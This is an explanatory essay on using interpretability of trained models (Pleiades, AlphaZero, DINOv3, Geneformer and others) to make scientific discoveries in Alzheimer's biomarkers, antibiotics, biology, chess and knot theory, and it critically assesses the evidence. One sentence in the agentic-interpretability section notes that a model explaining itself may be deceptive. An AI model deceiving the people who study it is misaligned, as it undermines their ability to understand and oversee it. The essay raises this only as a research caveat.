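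For Alzheimer's, the company used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and healthy people were well matched for age and sex. The samples yielded over 30 billion DNA fragments, and the company kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades' internal activity for the fragments into a summary of each region, then combined the summaries into one score per person.

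### Nine features that follow length

Goodfire's researchers expected this system to rely on methylation, which earlier work had linked to Alzheimer's. The regions had been chosen for their methylation. Their paper, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), describes how they first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from.

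To find out which information the classifier used to make the diagnosis, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

The team also plotted Pleiades' activity for fragments of different lengths and found that the points lay along a smooth U-shaped curve. Its curvature changed at certain lengths, including some with known biological meaning, such as 167 base pairs. This might mean that the model represents those lengths more precisely. This finding is the weakest part of the study, partly because the team describes 167 as a low point of the curvature in one place and a peak in another.

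The team tested whether fragment length alone could predict the disease. They did not change a fragment's length and run the classifier again, which would have been the most direct check.

### The proxy model

For each person, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, including the average length and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. That gave $7 \times 354 = 2{,}478$ candidate features, far too many for 81 people. To narrow them down, the team drew 100 random samples with replacement from the training group, selected useful features in each, and kept the 11 features selected at least 90 times. They used these 11 in a logistic regression.

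Before doing this, the team replaced every measurement by its rank within the same person. Suppose someone's fragments average 160, 165 and 170 base pairs in three regions, which gives ranks of 1, 2 and 3. If the laboratory's procedure shortens all fragments by 5 base pairs, the ranks stay the same. If only the third region's average changes, falling to 158, the ranks become 2, 3 and 1. The proxy model therefore uses which regions have short fragments compared with the same person's other regions, and can't use whether the person's fragments are short overall.

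The team then tested the model on 25 people from another group, OPTIMA. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Features in the model | AUC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
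| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Methylation and cell types were each barely better than guessing on their own, but each seemed to add some signal when combined with length. Length alone accounts for about 82% of the combined model's AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing. The study's text doesn't give the full Pleiades classifier's AUC on the same 25 people, so readers can't calculate from it how much of that classifier's advantage length explains.

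### How far 25 people can take the claim

With 25 people, one person can change the result. If 12 had Alzheimer's, each patient would take part in a twelfth of the comparisons behind the AUC, so one patient with a badly wrong score could lower it by up to 0.08. The interval for length barely excludes pure guessing. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the study doesn't establish that length is the better predictor.

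Methylation may also have done badly because the team reduced it to simple statistics, such as the average rate in each region. In *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions*, Pollard, Miller and colleagues (2026) instead compared the methylation tags on individual DNA fragments with those of six kinds of cell from the nervous system, and counted how many fragments resembled DNA from a particular kind of neuron. In 137 blood samples, the combined counts separated the diagnostic groups with an AUC above 0.85.

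That figure comes from a single collection of samples, while Goodfire tested its model on a separate group, so it isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's 0.55. Pollard and colleagues also couldn't find out where the patients' samples had been collected, and some of the researchers work for a company, Resonant. Still, their result makes it hard to dismiss methylation because of one poor score.

### What else could change the length

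Fragment length varies for reasons unrelated to the brain. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and the share of long ones fell. Two hours after the meal, the trend had reversed. If patients at a clinic had eaten breakfast and healthy volunteers had come in fasting, a classifier could use the resulting difference in fragment length to tell the two groups apart.

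Using ranks protects against anything that shifts all regions equally, but less well against changes in which cells the DNA comes from. Liu and colleagues also report that blood left too long in one common type of tube gains DNA from white blood cells. Goodfire's regions distinguish cell types, so the extra DNA would probably affect some more than others and change the ranks.

Age is another possible explanation, because *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* found that fragment size changed with age among 1,446 people. The OPTIMA group differed from the Oxford group in age, how doctors made the diagnosis, and perhaps how laboratories handled the samples. These differences make the test harder, so a feature that works in both groups looks more credible. But age would be a problem if, within OPTIMA, the patients were older or younger than the healthy people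 they were compared with.

The team also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and a comparison group. The AUC was 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62), so the classifier doesn't seem to detect neurodegeneration in general. The result is also slight evidence against a difference in how all patients' samples were handled, since that could have shown up here too, but it is not evidence against a problem confined to the Alzheimer's samples. Goodfire acknowledges that length may reflect either disease or a confounder, and that only laboratory work could establish a mechanism.

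### Is fragment length a discovery?

Cancer researchers have used fragment length for years. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 patent based on shorter fragments in cancer patients, and a 2019 study used fragmentation patterns across several cancers. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) covers 48 people with a recent stroke and 20 healthy people. Goodfire's team used the cancer work when choosing its seven measures, so the proxy model draws on expert knowledge as well as on Pleiades.

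Even in Alzheimer's, researchers had done some work on fragment length. The same review describes an exploratory study in which patients had as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it in fragments of about 166 and 500 base pairs, the lengths that correspond to one and three nucleosomes. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* found no significant difference in median length between 35 patients and 35 controls (167 and 165 base pairs).

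The second finding doesn't contradict Goodfire's, because ranking removes any overall difference in length. The new part may be the pattern across regions, in which some parts of the genome yield unusually short fragments compared with others. Goodfire's narrower statement, that nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's, is easier to defend than its title's claim of a "novel class" of biomarkers. The team's phrase "hypothesis triage" perhaps describes the study best. Pleiades gave the researchers a reason to try length before the many other things they could have measured.

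Goodfire and Prima Mente both gain from making the result sound more impressive. Goodfire's customer page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, presents it as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). Prima Mente is developing diagnostics and wants to design drugs. GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers, but doesn't explain what the rate measures.

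In January 2026, Goodfire wrote that validation in larger groups was under way. GEN reports that Pleiades itself is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on the model, mentions cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published test of the length classifier on a larger group.

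### A class of antibiotics tested in mice

An older project is an example of stronger evidence. In December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and their colleagues described in *Nature* a search for antibiotics that used the parts of molecules a model had relied on. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and which harmed human cells. They then trained networks on the results, representing each molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds.

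To find out why a molecule scored high for antibiotic activity, an algorithm removed atoms and bonds from it and looked for a smaller piece that still scored high. Chemists can read such a piece as a substructure. If many high-scoring molecules share a substructure that known antibiotics lack, it may define a new class of drug.

The team obtained and tested 283 compounds. Active compounds were more common in the classes suggested by the substructures. One class worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and the bacteria did not easily become resistant to it. In mice with infected skin or thigh muscle, treatment cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold. The compounds seem to work by disrupting the differences in electric charge and acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes.

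The researchers used the substructure the model had picked out to find compounds that killed bacteria and that chemists hadn't classed as antibiotics. Differences in meals or collection tubes couldn't explain the bacteria's deaths. The experiments don't prove that every atom in the substructure matters, or that the networks scored the molecules highly for the right chemical reason.

Biologists can't test fragment length in quite this way. It is probably a trace of dying cells and not a cause of Alzheimer's, so changing it probably wouldn't change the disease. They could instead check whether diseased brain cells release unusually short fragments from the regions in the proxy model. They need to study many more patients to find out whether the measurement is useful to doctors.

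### Hiding the answers

A sparse autoencoder can return thousands of features, too many to run hundreds of experiments on each. Before spending money in the laboratory, researchers want to know how often the features correspond to something real. They can estimate this by controlled rediscovery, in which they choose facts that experts already know, leave them out of the autoencoder's training, and check whether its features match them.

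Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with DINOv3, a general image model. They began with everyday scenes. The autoencoder had a feature that picked out the object reasonably well for 26% of the labelled kinds of object, such as people and toilets. The figure was 8% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in data, and 58% for an improved autoencoder.

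An autoencoder trained on 56,300 pictures of fish, without any information about anatomy, had features that matched about 70% of ten body parts by the same standard. Common parts were easier to recover than rare ones.

The butterfly test is closest to real research. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are separate species that have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists took decades to find small differences in their wings. The team trained autoencoders on 24,800 images of *Heliconius* butterflies and ranked the features by how well each separated the two species in three pairs of lookalike subspecies. The score they used is a rescaled AUC:

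$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\big|\text{AUC} - 0.5\big|$$

If a feature is stronger in the *erato* image in 95% of *erato*-*melpomene* image pairs, its selectivity is $2 \times 0.45 = 0.9$. A feature that is stronger in the *melpomene* image in 95% of pairs gets the same score, because either feature would help tell the species apart.

In all three pairs, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use, namely the hindwing fringe, the shape of the hindwing rays, or the position of a red patch on the forewing. In each pair, three to five of the top five features matched known traits. The ranking also exposed an error in the collection, since the image labelled *melpomene* that most activated one of the features actually showed an *erato*.

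### What a rediscovery is worth

This is good evidence that an expert who looks at only five features is likely to find a meaningful one. The ranking had access to the species labels but not the traits, so the method had to find where the wings differed. A biologist comparing two poorly studied species could reasonably try the same method.

The hit rate may be lower there, though. The hidden answers were traits that people had already seen and named, and these are probably easier to find than traits everyone has missed. The fish results support this, because the rarer body parts were harder to recover. A known answer also helps researchers choose settings. Beattie and colleagues found that an earlier layer of DINOv3 separated the butterflies better than the last one, and a team without known answers would have less evidence to guide such choices.

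The features that matched no known trait are the most interesting and the hardest to judge. One might be a trait that no biologist has noticed, or it might respond to the lighting in one museum's photographs. A test of rediscovery can't distinguish these cases, because both count as misses. The person who judged the butterfly features was also a co-author, so the judgments may have been generous. Beattie and colleagues describe real discovery as future work.

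Even a successful rediscovery doesn't show what a model relies on to make a decision. DINOv3 wasn't trained to tell these butterflies apart, and the autoencoder, like a probe, only found information that could be used to do so.

### Cells under the microscope

In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) asked whether the approach also works where people have less idea of what to expect than they do with butterfly wings. They studied networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of microscope images of human cells in which researchers had switched off particular genes.

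Most of the variation between such images is unrelated to the genes, because cells also grow, divide and crowd together. So the team measured how untreated cells vary and scaled those differences down before looking for features. It then used its own alternative to a sparse autoencoder. This method picks out the strongest patterns, subtracts them and searches what is left. The approach made a clear difference and gave 8,192 features.

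The comparison with expert features used CellProfiler, a program that calculates 964 specialist-designed features of cells. For each switched-off gene, the team looked for the feature most specific to it. The learned features did almost as well as CellProfiler's. The two sets also tended to succeed on the same genes, with a correlation of 0.71. They may measure similar things, but switching off some genes changes a cell so drastically that almost any sensible feature would respond.

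One learned feature was linked to genes for the proteins that stick cells together. When these genes are off, cells become small, round and isolated. The method for switching genes off sometimes fails, so a few cells in each image still look normal. In five images, an expert marked 31 of 124 cells as normal-looking, and 27 of those 31 were in areas where the feature was weak. No one had labelled individual cells for the model. If the result holds up, it would be useful because sorting cells by hand is slow, but the test covered only five images and one well-chosen feature.

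The network also stored information about how the experiments were run. Using the network's activity, a simple probe identified which of 272 experimental batches an image came from with 87.8% accuracy. Seventy-seven learned features were active at least 20 percentage points more often for one batch than for the rest, and some features responded to light leaking into the image. An autoencoder extracts this information along with the biology, so someone has to separate the two.

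Donhauser and colleagues call their features "clearly incomplete". Rebuilding the network's activity from these features preserved nearly all the information about cell types and drastic changes, but lost a substantial part of what distinguishes subtle changes, where a biologist would most want help.

### Proteins, genomes and single cells

InterPLM, a 2025 study by Elana Simon and James Zou, found a similar pattern in a protein model called ESM-2. In a single layer, up to 2,548 autoencoder features matched known concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box and was active on a protein whose entry in a standard database lacked that label. Another database showed that the protein did contain the pattern. The model had helped fill a gap in the records, though biologists already knew what a Nudix box was.

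Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA, and found a curved surface in its activity on which the distances between species follow their distances on the tree of life. No one had given the model a family tree. But closely related species have similar DNA, so a network that responds similarly to similar sequences would tend to place them close together anyway. Goodfire tried to separate the effect of evolutionary relatedness from that of sequence similarity, but critics doubt that it succeeded. Biologists already have the tree, so the finding is another rediscovery either way.

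Single-cell models learn from the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. In 2026, a researcher trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, and obtained more than 107,000 features. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched entries in databases of gene functions and interactions. The researcher then switched off each of the 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer in turn and recorded which features in later layers changed. Of the 20 features with the most connections, eight matched nothing in the databases.

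An earlier round of the same work missed these eight because it followed only 30 hand-picked features, and the selection favoured features with labels. The eight could represent biological processes that no one has described, or intermediate steps that are useful to the network but correspond to nothing in a cell. A biologist could list the genes that activate one of them most strongly, then disable those genes in living cells and see whether the cells change as the model predicts.

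## Can experts learn a concept that has no name?

Biologists need living cells to find out whether an unlabelled feature means anything. Chess players can test an unfamiliar idea much more easily, because programs far stronger than any person can evaluate the moves it leads to. Players also have names for most of what they look for on the board, so researchers can compare a program's features with a long list of expert ones. They have studied DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero most closely.

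AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search procedure uses the network repeatedly to explore how the game might continue, then picks a move.

### Looking for human concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to examine the network. To train a probe, they needed concepts that a computer can calculate for any position. They took some from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games.

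The team trained separate probes for every layer of the network and for copies saved at different points in training, which showed where and when each concept became readable. For many concepts, the probes did badly at every layer for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, their accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so of the 20 main layers and levelled off in the later ones. According to the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a probe could eventually account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

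McGrath and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of human concepts to AlphaZero's predictions of the result, much as psychologists had fitted weights to experts' judgements. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the weights ended up close to the piece values that beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material (the value of the pieces on the board) became important early in training, and king safety, mobility and threats became important later.

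Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view just by watching games between the saved copies, before seeing any of these results. He thought the copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that the copy from step 64,000 was stronger mainly in king safety.

However, a strong preference in one network isn't necessarily a fact about chess. The team trained AlphaZero four times and looked at how each network replied to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave almost as much to another. Many players today consider the two replies equally good.

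### What the probes missed

The team could find only concepts it had a formula for. Even some of those, especially ones about pawns, were hard to read from any layer. Others, such as threats, were readable in the early layers but less so in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the second half must be doing something else, perhaps choosing a move or computing features that were not on the list. The team tried splitting the activations into recurring patterns without labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

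Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drift in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. A layer near the output may hold little except the choice of move, so this drop doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain chess ideas unknown to people.

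The probes' mistakes suggested one way AlphaZero differs from Stockfish. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score, the probe's prediction was much better for White than the actual score. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. The team suggests that Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because separate code follows exchanges of pieces to the end, while AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account. If so, the difference comes from how the programs are built, and chess players can't learn anything from it.

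### Searching without a list

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; first version posted in 2023) started from AlphaZero's choices to find concepts that people might not have. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Because a plan takes several moves, they looked for directions that distinguish whole sequences of positions.

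They first searched AlphaZero's games for positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. Any difference between the two reflects something AlphaZero learned late, which is less likely to be elementary.

In each position, AlphaZero's search follows one line of play that it ends up choosing and many others that it rejects. The team looked for a vector $v$ that gives the positions on the chosen line a higher score than those on the rejected lines:

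$$\min_{v}\ \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ holds those at the same depth of a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The quantity to be minimised, $\|v\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so that the vector contains little that is irrelevant. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require the left side to be larger by some margin.)

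Suppose the network had only three activations. After the first move, the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by $(2, 0, 1)$, and after the second by $(2, -1, 0)$. With a margin of 1, the vectors $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$ both work, since both give a difference of exactly 1 after each move. Their sizes are 0.5 and 2, so the method picks the first, which uses a single activation.

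The team reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. It also skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.

### Can another network learn it?

This procedure gives a vector for almost any position, but many of those vectors are useless or apply to only one position. The team therefore tested whether a second network could learn each concept from examples.

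1. Find other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The team calls these prototypes.
2. Take an earlier copy of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train this copy on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities come closer to those of the finished network.
4. Test it on prototypes it has not seen.

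When the team instead trained the same copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it improved much less on the unseen prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the copy to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes therefore seem unusually instructive in general, which makes it harder to tell whether a student has learned one particular idea from them. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

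### Is it new to people?

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The team ran positions from both through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied, $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^{\text{human}}$ for the human ones. It then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

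Each term is the error that remains when the best combination of directions is used to rebuild the vector. If this error is 0.5 for the human directions and 0.3 for AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.2. The team kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every $k$ it tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

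One comparison gave some reason to expect new concepts. In one of the two layers the team searched, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The raw inputs showed no such difference.

But the filter measures what happens in grandmasters' games, so a plan that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to use could be counted as new. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so the comparison probably favours those games a little.

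### A queen leaves the attack

In one prototype of such a concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, which stands on f8 with weakened defences. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row so that White's pieces can regroup on the other side of the board.

According to Schut and colleagues, the move is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. It looks wrong because it takes pressure off the king and gives Black plenty of time to respond. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

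### Four grandmasters

The team then tested whether people could learn these concepts. It recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In the first round, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

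A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, and they couldn't have done so by memorising answers, since the puzzles in the last round were new. The team also assigned puzzles to rounds at random, so the later ones shouldn't be easier on average. But each round had only four puzzles per concept, so any one player could easily have improved by luck.

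Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each change was a whole number and the changes total 11 puzzles (about 13 × 0.85), the standard error is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. A cruder check counts only how many scores rose or fell. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

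Even a real improvement could have come from something other than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the obvious move is usually wrong in these positions and start looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly search for surprising moves. The first grandmaster, who went from 0 to 5 and accounts for almost half the total gain, might have learned several concepts or only what kind of answer was scored as correct.

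A fairly simple control could separate these explanations. Some grandmasters would study random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second round, and then everyone would take the same final test. The team ran this control with networks but not with people. It would need more than four participants, and there are few world champions to recruit.

### What the players learned

The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and some of the moves "something new" or "not natural". They found the positions very complicated, and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

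One player missed all four puzzles for a certain concept before studying and solved two of four afterwards. In one of the missed puzzles, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

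In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues, who themselves wrote the descriptions of the concepts, admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

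"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" suggests that AlphaZero's advantage comes less from new ideas than from using known ones where people wouldn't consider them. Human players learn rules such as "don't give up the queen" and "keep pawns in front of your king", which save time but also rule out some good moves. If this explanation is right, the grandmasters may have learned more about when to distrust their rules, which would be valuable but hard to write down as a single concept.

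### Learning from programs without opening them

Players can also learn from a program without looking inside it. According to Schut and colleagues, people have mostly done so by asking chess engines to evaluate particular positions or moves. Some have studied AlphaZero's games and picked out patterns by hand. Researchers have also started to ask whether human players have adopted its ideas.

A player can get better in this way without learning a concept that only the program had. The player may have memorised the program's answer to a position, which helps if that position comes up again, or may have become bolder after seeing that strange moves sometimes win. Schut and colleagues point out that people who study a program's games still see them through human concepts, which limits what they can find.

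Studying a program's games requires no access to its network's activations, so it is a baseline for methods that require it. To justify the effort of searching a network for vectors, studying prototypes chosen with those vectors should teach players more than studying the program's games for the same number of hours.

### New words

The grandmasters improved without having a word for anything they learned, so people evidently don't need a name for a concept to start learning it. But a grandmaster who wanted to teach a colleague one of AlphaZero's concepts could do little more than share the puzzles, because they would need a name to discuss it.

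Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use chess to explain how the new words they propose would help. Chess players developed words such as "fork" and "pin" by playing and talking together, and their discussions would be very long without them. A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. A list of every activation in AlphaZero would be exact but would describe only one position. The statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to understand, but a player couldn't use it to choose a move.

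A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", where M stands for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

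Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any concept with existing words if they use enough of them, but argue that a long description is hard to combine with anything else. English speakers who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily talk about houseboats and courthouses. Schut and colleagues add that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept look like the old ones, because the words refer to the old ones.

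Hewitt and colleagues tried their proposal on a language model. Such a model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding, $e$, leaving all the model's existing parameters $\theta$ as they were:

$$e^{*} = \arg\min_{e} L(\theta, e)$$

The loss $L$ came from preference data, which show the responses that fit the intended meaning better. People can then use the new word in an ordinary prompt. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied.

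Both words stand for ideas that people already had, so the experiments show that people can teach a model a word. A third word, "good$_M$", instead stands for the model's own standard of a good response, and using it in prompts helped the researchers see what kinds of response the model rates highly.

This is not yet a word that a person understands. The meaning of "good$_M$" is stored as a list of numbers, and people have to infer it from what the model writes when they use the word, much as the grandmasters had to infer concepts from puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and think a new word will succeed only if its meaning is just beyond what people already know.

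### A model that teaches

A human teacher finds out what a pupil already knows and chooses the next example accordingly. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should do the same. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a user, keeps track of what the user does and doesn't understand, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question, so that the user can learn to understand the model better.

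Schut and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It would then introduce a new concept under a made-up name, such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles for it, and answer the player's questions. They also suggest a simpler form of interaction that needs no language. A player who didn't see why a move was wrong could play it against AlphaZero and see the reply.

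The imagined tutor is a language model, and its explanation of a move might only repeat what chess books say, whereas the moves in the puzzles come straight from AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend examining the internals directly when a model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two by having researchers alter a model's internals while it explains what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

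Their paper contains no experiments, and they explain why these would be hard to run. The user's replies shape what the model teaches next, so no two people get the same lesson, and researchers can't easily repeat a session or isolate what made it work. Language models could stand in for some of the users, but people may still be unable to learn a concept that one model can teach another. Kim and colleagues therefore want to judge the method by whether people do better at a real task afterwards. In chess, researchers could give one group of players a tutor and another group the same puzzles without one, then compare how many new puzzles each group solves.

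## Can a theorem or a physical law be drawn from a trained network?

A chess player can use an idea without being able to state it, but mathematicians and physicists need an exact statement that they can prove or calculate with. A trained network usually returns only a number for each input, so people have to find the underlying formula themselves.

### Two descriptions of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Two knots are the same if you can bend one into the other without cutting it. Drawings of the same knot can look different, so mathematicians compare knots by their invariants, which are quantities that don't depend on the drawing.

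Some knot invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and definite lengths. Other invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and nobody knew of a link between the signature and the hyperbolic geometry.

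In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature. They calculated the geometric invariants and the signature for a large set of random knots, then trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometry. On new knots, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that the two were related, but it didn't show how.

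The team then used gradient saliency to rank the geometric measurements. The top three all describe the region next to the knot. If you thicken the knot into a tube, then cut the tube's surface open and flatten it, you get a parallelogram. One side, $\lambda$, runs along the knot, and the other, $\mu$, goes once around the tube. The three measurements are the length of $\lambda$ and, when $\lambda$ lies horizontally, the horizontal and vertical parts of $\mu$. A new network that received only these three numbers did as well as the first. This was a stronger result than the ranking because it showed that the three were enough.

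### From three numbers to a theorem

The ranking didn't show how the three numbers combine. The team plotted them against the signature, saw a curved relationship, and looked for a quantity that would straighten it. They defined the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

Here $K$ is the knot, $\mu$ is written as a complex number, and Re is the real part, which is the horizontal one. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and far from zero if it leans heavily. For the stevedore knot, $\lambda$ is 3.928 and $\mu$ is $0.724 + 1.016i$, so the slope is

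$$\frac{3.928 \times 0.724}{0.724^2 + 1.016^2} \approx 1.83$$

One knot has a signature of 0. Another, with 12 crossings, has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. In both cases, the slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the original network, so the slope contained all the predictive information that the network had extracted.

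The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the two is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed numbers. Several large sets of knots agreed with it, but it is false. The researchers found counterexamples by building knots from specially chosen braids.

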